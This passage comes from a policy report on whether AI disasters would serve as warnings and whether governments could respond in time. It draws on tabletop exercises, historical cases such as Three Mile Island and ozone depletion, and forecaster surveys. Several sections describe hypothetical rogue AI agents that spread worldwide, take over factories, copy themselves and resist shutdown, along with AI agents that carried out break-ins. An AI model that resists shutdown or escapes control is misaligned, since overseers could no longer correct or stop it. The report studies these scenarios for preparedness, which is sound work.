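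The analysis so far assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Developers' mutual calls for pacing after July 2026 can fit that assumption, because a player in the suicide region expects to lose whether it leads or follows. It should therefore want everyone to slow down together, and it risks little by saying so. The model can't easily explain a player slowing down alone. OpenAI's delay of some training runs comes closer to that, and it suggests that a company can fall slightly behind without losing everything. Several companies already sell competing models, so the follower's share of today's market is above zero. This is weak evidence about states, though, and about AGI. A government could tolerate second place in chatbots but regard second place in AGI as the end of its independence.

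### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The race model represents a warning only by its effect on a few numbers. In August 2026, a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt looked at the warning events themselves and listed eight conditions that a warning would have to meet to produce an effective response.

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people now know.
2. Timely: it comes while prevention is still possible.
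3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: people experience it as a single moment, so they can't get used to it gradually.
5. Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development and doesn't make them want more of it.
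8. Response available: a well-formed policy exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

The first condition is part of the arrival claim, and the second is the timing probability, *t*. The other six affect *d*, which covers recognition and the quality of the response. The researchers graded several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on each condition except the last, which depends more on the state of policy than on the event. Their reasoning was roughly as follows.

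| Event | Reasons to expect it | Obstacles to an effective response |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused pandemic | AI already lets more people attempt to develop dangerous pathogens, and safeguards are imperfect | Nobody may be able to show that AI helped; the emergency would occupy governments while AI development continued; people would want AI's help against the disease |
| AI in military command | It is already happening: an estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven targeting system | Much of it is secret, the change has been gradual, and the armed forces like the results |
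| Armed robots in war or policing | Ukraine captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines | Each step so far has caused little stir; people may blame the police or the manufacturer; many would rather lose machines than soldiers |
| Far better drone software | AI will probably surpass humans at software before hardware | Governments may see an opportunity and invest more; only those that have fallen behind may be alarmed |
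| Cyberattack on infrastructure | AI agents have already carried out most of the work in some intrusions | People expect such attacks and may get used to them; the obvious remedy is AI for defence; in a war, people would blame the enemy |

The main problem with a pandemic is establishing whether AI helped cause it. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign that AI was used. The best evidence would probably be a user's conversations with a model, but the company running the model may not have kept them, or may prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model that no company monitors.

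Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI, because the speed of the work can reveal an AI agent. They can also make a strong impression, though this evidently depends more on disruption to daily life than on technical skill. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States, and collected a ransom of $4.4 million. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations. Drivers queued and bought in panic, prices rose, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians. It did more direct damage, but the power cut lasted a few hours and left little impression outside the security profession.

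The researchers' doubts about cyberattacks concern how people would respond after noticing one. After the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude, Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers had misused also made the model crucial for defence. A government that accepted this argument would respond to a serious attack by deploying more AI. The researchers accept that people would lose patience with this approach if the disruption continued.

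Few of the doubts in the table are about whether warnings will come. Two of the five kinds of event have partly happened, and the researchers think the others are plausible. Most of the doubts are about what happens afterwards, when people fail to connect the harm to AI or decide that more AI is the answer. This gives some support to the view that the claim that institutions will act is weaker than the claim that warnings will come. But the choice of conditions favors that result, since five of the seven graded conditions concern the response and only one concerns whether warnings come.

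The researchers, who already wanted a halt to AI development, also assigned the grades themselves. Their standard of success most affects the backlash condition. If a pandemic led to tighter controls on synthetic DNA and better vaccine distribution, they would count it as a failed warning because AI development would continue. An incrementalist might call the same outcome an adequate response.

A strong result on one condition can also make up for a weak result on another. For example, people already expect more cyberattacks, but a sufficiently destructive one would still come as a shock. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the conditions as independent requirements, in which case six conditions with an 80% chance each would all be met only 26% of the time. The researchers conclude only that a world without any effective warning is quite plausible.

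The table includes no events in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes; the researchers leave those to later work. Investigators know that AI agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but hardly anyone outside the companies felt any effect, so it would have nearly the reverse of a pandemic's profile.

### When a correct response comes too late

A government could meet every condition on the response side and still fail because it no longer had the means to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how that might happen. It considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Under it, governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and let rival states verify all this.

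Such a regime works best before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because training is much easier to police than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Developers also make many copies during training. A government that ordered a company to delete a model could not reliably prove to other governments that every copy was gone, even if it was.

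Barnett describes 15 developments that could remove the option of restraint, many of which reinforce one another. The spread of hardware is among the more familiar. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but smugglers and lawful buyers are moving chips into more countries. A regime could tolerate some untracked chips, but nobody knows how many. The danger depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total.

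Algorithmic progress makes each untracked chip more useful. By various estimates, it cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train and that inspectors can't reliably find clusters smaller than 100. A hidden cluster could train an equally capable model after a little over six years at the slower rate, or after about 20 months at the faster one. Better chips, or methods of training one model across many small clusters, would shorten both periods.

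Institutions could lose the chance to contain a dangerous model within a day of its release. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, a ban on new training runs leaves the existing danger in place. If the model can also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down, only desperate options remain. According to Barnett, a report from the research organisation RAND considers electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet, and even these might not be enough.

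Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones include AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to accept inspections and leaders' unwillingness to enforce an agreement, all of which a frightening event could plausibly change. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical: continued algorithmic progress, a new and more efficient kind of AI, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a dangerous model. So a warning might produce the political will for a halt after the means to carry it out were gone.

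Another reason the most decisive warnings may come too late is that a dangerous model may already exist by then. Barnett defines a dangerous model as one that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build another that could, or do either after modification. An event alarming enough to convince most governments may well involve such a model, in which case governments would have to police its use as well as the training of its successors. There may be no sign that the point of no return is near, because nobody can yet measure how much proliferation or capability is too much. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare early and not wait for clearer evidence.

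This argument depends on the need for such a demanding regime. Barnett concedes that the monitoring matters less to governments that would accept lower assurance, for instance by relying on legal liability or on companies' safety reports. For them, the point of no return is later, or there may not be one. The broad definition is also a problem for Barnett's plan, which would let existing models keep running on the assumption that they are not yet dangerous in this sense. If one of them already is, banning further training would not be enough.

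Still, the immediate recommendations fall well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties as evidence that distrustful rivals can accept intrusive inspections. An incrementalist who puts a high probability on an adequate response has good reason to support these measures, because they make the response more likely to still work.

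### Tabletop exercises

In tabletop exercises, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. Several organisations published exercises about AI in 2025 and 2026, usually as short reports of what the players discussed.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of officials and experts facing an AI that nobody controls. It reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, they acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world and begun taking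 over factories.

In the first half, players kept returning to the question of who was responsible. Some wanted to mobilise if it was China, in case China moved against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so an early mistake about the cause could have ruined the response to the real danger. Players found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences.

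When players knew the cause, those in every run wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. They asked for ways to shut down selected systems, backups for essential services, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. Many thought the United States lacked the capabilities to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. In every run, some players also wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack so they could build AI-enabled defences. Smith and colleagues' list of the capabilities and plans players asked for does not include a limit on frontier AI development. This fits the fear that a cyberattack would increase demand for AI, although players in the middle of an emergency might leave longer-term policy for later.

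A RAND exercise on biological risk produced a similar result. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The scenario specified AI's role, so attribution was not a problem, but participants still gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

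European officials had trouble earlier in the process, when they had to recognize the crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers, with 15 to 20 in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

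The second half of the exercise introduced an equally capable competitor with few safeguards, whose weights anyone could download. The ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer was useless against it. Measures that might have worked in the first half could no longer work in the second, which is a small version of Barnett's problem.

Players in another exercise also found that nobody had planned for such events. At a simulation in Washington in April 2025, participants playing US agencies and foreign governments had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already urged the US government to write plans for specific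 AI emergencies, set triggers for using them and hold regular drills. Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

These exercises are better evidence about preparation than about how governments would finally respond. The RAND crises unfold over two scripted turns, so players can't discover whether their choices would have worked, and no session lasts long enough for a legislature to pass a law or for two countries to negotiate a limit. The exercises described here also cover only a handful of the 32 kinds of AI crisis in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The paper divides crises into loss of control, concentration of power, biological harm and cyber harm, then splits each by three two-way distinctions, such as whether anyone intended the outcome.

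AI companies have also been rehearsing, mainly for the reaction against themselves. Curi (2026) reported on these preparations in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. According to Raw Story's summary of that report, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are considering how the public and Washington might turn on them after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out a service such as banking or the internet. This counts against the prediction that a cyberattack would produce no backlash, because executives who expected an attack only to increase demand for AI defences would have little reason to rehearse.

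## Warnings and responses in other fields

Historians can usually find out whether a response worked, unlike players in a tabletop exercise. Students of military surprise have long used real cases to learn where warnings fail. The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) describes a book that separates two kinds of failure. In a Type A failure, an intelligence service fails to detect a threat or communicate it. In a Type B failure, policymakers get the warning but don't act on it. Henry Kissinger reportedly described a problem between these two when he said, "You warned me, but you did not convince me."

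These types don't exactly match the two claims about AI, because an intelligence warning is an analyst's judgement and a warning shot is an event. But anyone who makes the response claim is predicting that governments and developers will avoid Type B failures.

### Surprise despite warning

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, asked in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States. Zarate and Sokolski (2009) summarise her answer in *Nuclear Heuristics*. American intelligence had the relevant information, but the clues that pointed to an attack (the signals) were hard to pick out from a much larger mass of irrelevant information (the noise), and the analysts worked separately in the different armed services. Signals that later looked unmistakable had been ambiguous at the time, and plenty of evidence supported the wrong interpretations.

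*Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the failure to anticipate the Pearl Harbor attack with the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Aerial photographs showed in October that this judgment was wrong, early enough for President Kennedy to choose among several responses. Wohlstetter concluded that governments can't count on foresight and should prepare a range of responses, including limited ones that make sense while the evidence is still ambiguous.

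A government whose only available response is drastic will tend to wait for certainty. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor in which Schelling, an economist, laments that people can't "rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. SKMurphy thinks this explains why the passengers of United Flight 93 fought back on September 11, 2001, since earlier crashes that morning had shown them that theirs was not an ordinary hijacking.

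In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) put more of the blame on leaders. He examined Germany's attacks on western Europe and the Soviet Union, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and found that intelligence services generally did warn but political leaders didn't believe them. Stalin, for example, had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but thought he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

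Betts (1978) argued in an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that better organisation can't prevent such failures, because evidence stays ambiguous, leaders have little time, and institutional reforms decay. Correcting one error can also encourage the opposite error. Before the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, officials dismissed fresh signs of an attack because finished assessments had judged war unlikely. During the Cyprus crisis a year later, American policymakers relied on the latest raw reports and neglected the finished analysis.

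False alarms make real warnings even harder to recognize. Israel's commanders had thought war more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he couldn't persuade his colleagues in the autumn, when he was right. Betts also cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if an attacker calls off an attack because the victim is ready, the warning has worked but will look like a mistake.

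Against Betts, the Israeli security institute INSS (2024) argues that bias and groupthink can't explain why every twentieth-century decision to open a war with a strategic surprise succeeded. Some victims must have been less biased than others, so some should have escaped. The objection shows that leaders' psychology isn't the whole explanation. But attackers who had lost the advantage of surprise could cancel, and their plans wouldn't appear in a list of attacks that went ahead.

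Even a warning that is correct, specific and public may not be enough. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies identified the likely timing and plausible forms of the attack. The government declassified much of this, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response lacked the warning's clarity and urgency. But it is hard to say what response short of war would have stopped the invasion, so leaders may have recognised the danger but had no adequate option.

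George and Holl (1997) named the gap between warning and response in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, which covers international crises and civil conflicts that diplomats might have prevented. Specialists already agreed that prevention needs early warning. George and Holl argued that earlier warning doesn't by itself produce earlier action, because a leader who takes a warning seriously then has to make a hard and possibly unpopular decision, and it is easier to doubt the warning. A government that would have to restrict its own leading AI companies has the same incentive to doubt warnings about AI.

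### Policy windows

Military surprise mostly concerns leaders who must act within days or weeks. AI legislation is slower, and political scientists have studied how disasters affect that kind of policy. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in US health and transport policy, described three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists develop, and the state of politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a proposal can get onto the agenda when the streams meet in a brief "policy window", which a crisis or accident can open.

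Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close unused, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution. The solution therefore has to exist before the window opens. In a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, Kingdon wrote that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". When a suitable problem comes along, they attach their solution to it.

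Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines which disasters have this effect by comparing the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland calls these sudden disasters "focusing events" because they make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem.

- Earthquakes: scientists and engineers had already organised to promote safer building and more research. When an earthquake struck, they could turn the discussion in Congress towards reducing future damage.
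- Hurricanes: no comparable group existed, so the discussion was mostly about relief for the victims.
- Oil spills: Congress had been deadlocked over spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Outrage at the highly visible damage broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.
- Nuclear accidents: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and politicians were already sharply divided over nuclear power.

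The comparison between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most useful one for AI. Both do visible damage, so Congress probably responded differently because of the people who were ready to use the event. Preparation isn't enough by itself, since legislators had worked on bills for fourteen years before the oil spill without passing one. Like Three Mile Island, the break-in at Hugging Face left almost nothing for the public to see.

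### Five cases compared

The table applies the same questions to five well-known cases. In each case, people had some warning before the event it is named after, or before the harm became widespread.

| Case | Was there a warning? | Did decision-makers recognise it? | Highest level of response | Did the response address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A nearly identical fault at another plant in 1977 | Not until the accident | Binding rules | Largely |
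| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | A contractor's warning about fire in 1966 | Not until the fire | Voluntary change, including a long halt to crewed flights | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | A theory in 1974 and measurements in 1985 | Yes, before most of the harm | Limits on production, with checks | Yes |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Earlier al-Qaeda attacks and an intelligence briefing | Not adequately until the attacks | Binding rules, and two wars | Aviation security did; the invasion of Iraq did not |
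| COVID-19 | Earlier escapes of viruses from laboratories | Partly; the pandemic's origin is disputed | Binding limits on US government funding | Unknown, because the cause is unknown |

An unusually clear warning preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Misled by their instruments, operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer saw how dangerous the mistake could have been and urged the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not sent them by March 1979, when the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators made the same mistake. They took more than two hours to stop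 the leak, and about half the core melted.

The response to the accident was much better than the response to the near miss, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since. A presidential commission investigated, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for months and tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share reports of incidents, so that a warning from one plant would reach the others. Birkland's finding of limited results is mainly about national politics and understates what regulators and plant owners did.

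The reforms did not keep everyone alert, and the decay that Betts described occurred at Davis-Besse, the plant that had supplied the first warning. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the coolant. Inspectors had let the plant postpone the check that found the hole.

NASA also learned from a disaster that it might have prevented. The three astronauts of Apollo 1 died on January 27, 1967, when a fire broke out in their cabin during a rehearsal on the launch pad. General Electric, a contractor, had warned Apollo managers about the danger of fire the year before. But NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire, and managers did not classify the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

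*Will there be warning shots?* describes how well NASA could diagnose the Apollo 1 fire. Investigators identified probable causes, including worn insulation on a silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant pipe. The oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse, and the crew couldn't open the hatch without first releasing the cabin's pressure, using controls behind the fire. NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin's atmosphere for launch. It flew no astronauts for 21 months. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

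The response ranks only third on the scale from attention to verified limits, because NASA was changing its own conduct. Yet it dealt with the cause better than many laws do. NASA wanted the programme to succeed, no astronaut could fly until it was satisfied, and its engineers understood the spacecraft. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI developers don't understand their models this well. When a model misbehaves, they can retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but they can't trace the fault to a specific cause like the worn wire. So an AI company that voluntarily paused might have time to investigate but still not find the cause. Better tools for examining models would weaken this argument.

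Governments acted on ozone depletion before it became a catastrophe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were breaking down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, based on that theory and early supporting evidence. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Satellites had recorded low values too, but software had flagged them as possible errors.

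Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. The treaty at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required countries to phase them out. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. Countries report their production and restrict trade with those outside the treaty, and scientists can check the results by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

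The treaty belongs at the fifth level of response and grew out of weaker measures. That sequence fits the incrementalists' hopes, although governments acted on less evidence than many of them now ask for. The problem was easier than AI in one important way, because industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals that did the same job. Commenting on Nate Soares's essay *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Another commenter, LawrenceC, added that research towards AGI is far more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban, and that it makes money, while weapons are expensive to maintain.

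Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample to Sandberg's conclusion, since many states have wanted them and few have built them. A commenter called Mau thinks limiting their spread has been much harder than banning risky virus research would be. LawrenceC replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and could press smaller states that relied on them for security. That suggests an agreement on AI would depend heavily on whether the United States and China came to see its spread as a threat to both of them.

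The US government received warnings before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and showed the will to act after them. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000, and President George W. Bush was told in an August 2001 briefing that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. After the attacks, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers within seven weeks and also put it in charge of airport screening. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, and American forces invaded Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based.

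In 2003 the United States also invaded Iraq, whose government had no operational part in the September 11 attacks. *Will there be warning shots?* gives nearly the same explanation Kingdon would: some officials already wanted to topple that government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Congress had made regime change in Iraq official American policy in 1998. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion text draws a hopeful lesson for pause advocates, who might likewise use a minor disaster caused by a weak AI to win a ban on superintelligence.

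But anyone with a proposal ready can wait for a disaster, including a company that wants government contracts for AI defence or an official who wants to beat China. If a policy window favours whoever is best prepared, a strong response to an AI incident could easily make the danger worse. Counting new laws alone is therefore a misleading way to measure a response.

### COVID-19 and risky virus research

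Advocates of a halt to AI development often cite COVID-19 as evidence that even an enormous shock may not change dangerous research. Some virologists do gain-of-function research, which in its riskiest form makes a virus deadlier or more contagious to study it. Biosecurity experts had worried about this work before the pandemic, and viruses had already escaped from laboratories. SARS, for example, infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

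*Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance that research had caused millions of COVID-19 deaths should have been enough for governments to ban such research, without knowing where the virus came from. A ban would also have had few downsides, because few researchers do the most dangerous work and, according to the paper, it has produced negligible benefits. Yet as of August 2025 such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and the subject had become more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to achieve.

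The argument is too strong about the United States, which paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 after a series of accidents in federal laboratories. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. In 2024, four years into the pandemic, the White House issued a broader policy on risky pathogen research. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The companion concedes in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the work.

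The suspension is in effect a binding rule for anyone who relies on federal money. It doesn't cover privately funded research, for which the order only asked officials to propose a strategy. The response also took more than five years, which would make it useless if the danger were growing as fast as AI capabilities are. And since a president can reverse an executive order, the rule may last no longer than the 2014 pause did.

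The argument is much stronger internationally. In 2024 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a resolution urging countries to manage biological risks in laboratories. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it mainly covers preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines and treatments, and doesn't prohibit gain-of-function research. The United States, a major funder of virus research, left the WHO in January 2026. No treaty gives inspectors the power to check that countries have stopped making viruses more dangerous.

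The origin of COVID-19 is uncertain, but many scientists think that the virus came from wild animals. China banned the trade in wild land animals for food in February 2020, within two months of reporting the outbreak. If those scientists are right, China responded quickly to roughly the right cause, and stricter laboratory safety rules would not have prevented the pandemic. COVID-19 is a good model for a disaster in which investigators dispute AI's role, but a weaker one for a disaster whose cause nobody doubts.

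It is also only one case, as Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the discussion of So8res's essay. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, but still put the chance of getting the government to behave sanely about AI at only around 10%.

### Famous failures and forgotten successes

These cases can't show how often institutions respond well, because people remember disasters and forget the ones that were prevented. According to the introduction to a podcast with Betts on the US Army War College's War Room, thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but get less attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that institutions deal adequately with 90 of every 100 warnings, and that 80% of the failures but only 5% of the successes become famous. Historians would then have 8 famous failures and 4 or 5 famous successes to study. Judging from these, they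 would think institutions fail nearly two thirds of the time, when the actual rate is 10%.

Hindsight can also make the warnings look better than they were. Christoph Meyer of King's College London noticed how often people claim that leaders ignored good warnings, as they do about the Rwandan genocide. He suspects that writers exaggerate the quality of past warnings and underestimate how hard it is to know whom to believe (*When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, King's College London, 2019). In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Ikani similarly objects to sorting every case into success or failure. The response to September 11 would be hard to put in either category.

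These biases give some reason to be more optimistic about the response claim than the famous cases suggest. But AI also differs from most regulated industries in that a catastrophe on the scale pause advocates fear might leave nobody able to learn from it. *Will there be warning shots?* credits the Federal Aviation Administration with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours by learning from every crash. Regulators could do this because a crash kills at most a few hundred people, and everyone else can still improve the next aircraft.

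For a danger like that, the responses to Davis-Besse in 1977 and to the fire warning in 1966 matter more than the reforms that followed Three Mile Island and Apollo 1. Both earlier warnings came from people who understood the danger, but neither prevented the accident. Regulators and engineers responded well only after disasters that they could survive. The early limits on CFCs show that governments can sometimes act sooner, at least when the remedy is cheap. There must also be near misses in nuclear power and spaceflight that engineers handled so well that few people outside those industries have heard of them.

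## Surveys of forecasters, experts and the public

In April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The institute published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

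The project had 22 participants, eleven of them sceptics and eleven "concerned". The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two subject experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, all 22 read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

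Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In a survey afterwards, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

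### The search for cruxes

Organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they gave the probability of a yes answer and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated how much two people could expect to disagree once they knew the answer.

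The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by about 5%, or a little over one percentage point. A yes would widen the gap, raising the concerned participant's estimate to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%. The gap would narrow only after a no, which would lower the concerned participant's estimate to 19.4%.

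Five per cent is a small share, but the method made a large share hard to achieve. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of raising that estimate to 1%. The researchers had also chosen people because they strongly disagreed.

Several of the questions resemble the arrival claim or the response claim. For each question, the table gives each group's median probability that the answer will be yes, and the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk if the answer is yes and if it is no.

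| Event by 2030 | Resembles | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | Arrival | 17% | 3% | 32% | 22% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Arrival | 25% | 1% | 25% | 23% |
| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 listed AI policies | Response | 36% | 50% | 18% | 28% |
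| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | Response | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Countries enforce an international pause of at least six months | Response | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The arrival questions explained more of the gap. The first would close about 1.6% of a typical pair's disagreement and the second about 5%. The question about the twelve policies would close almost none of it, and the question about a pause would widen it slightly.

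The two groups may still agree on the arrival claim, that a warning would come before any catastrophe. The sceptics were asked only whether a disaster would happen by 2030, and they thought it unlikely largely because they doubted AI would be that dangerous so soon. A sceptic could give a disaster a 3% chance and still be confident that there would be early signs of any real danger.

The questions about responses show more about what people consider adequate. The concerned group thought a US testing requirement was very likely, and gave it a much higher chance than the sceptics did, but the median participant's estimate of the risk would be the same with or without one. An enforced pause would more than halve that estimate, but both groups thought a pause very unlikely. On this report's scale of responses, a testing requirement is a binding rule, and an enforced international pause is close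 to a verified limit on development. So at least some people who were worried about AI expected governments to act but thought the action would not help much.

### What participants expected from institutions

Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of long-term disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and whether society will respond adequately. Sceptics expected developers to build in safeguards and governments to react to early harm. One said that an AI doing something bad would not be enough to raise his estimate of the risk, because humanity acts like an immune system. Concerned participants pointed to weak international action on nuclear weapons and climate change, and argued that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

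The groups also differed by centuries on how much time institutions would have. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A sceptic can therefore think governments are slow and still expect them to respond in time. Sceptics also gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because of coordinated decisions, high costs or something else.

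Some sceptics named society's reaction as their biggest disagreement with the other side, but no concerned participant named policy responses. This is some evidence that the concerned group, at least, did not consider society's response central to the dispute.

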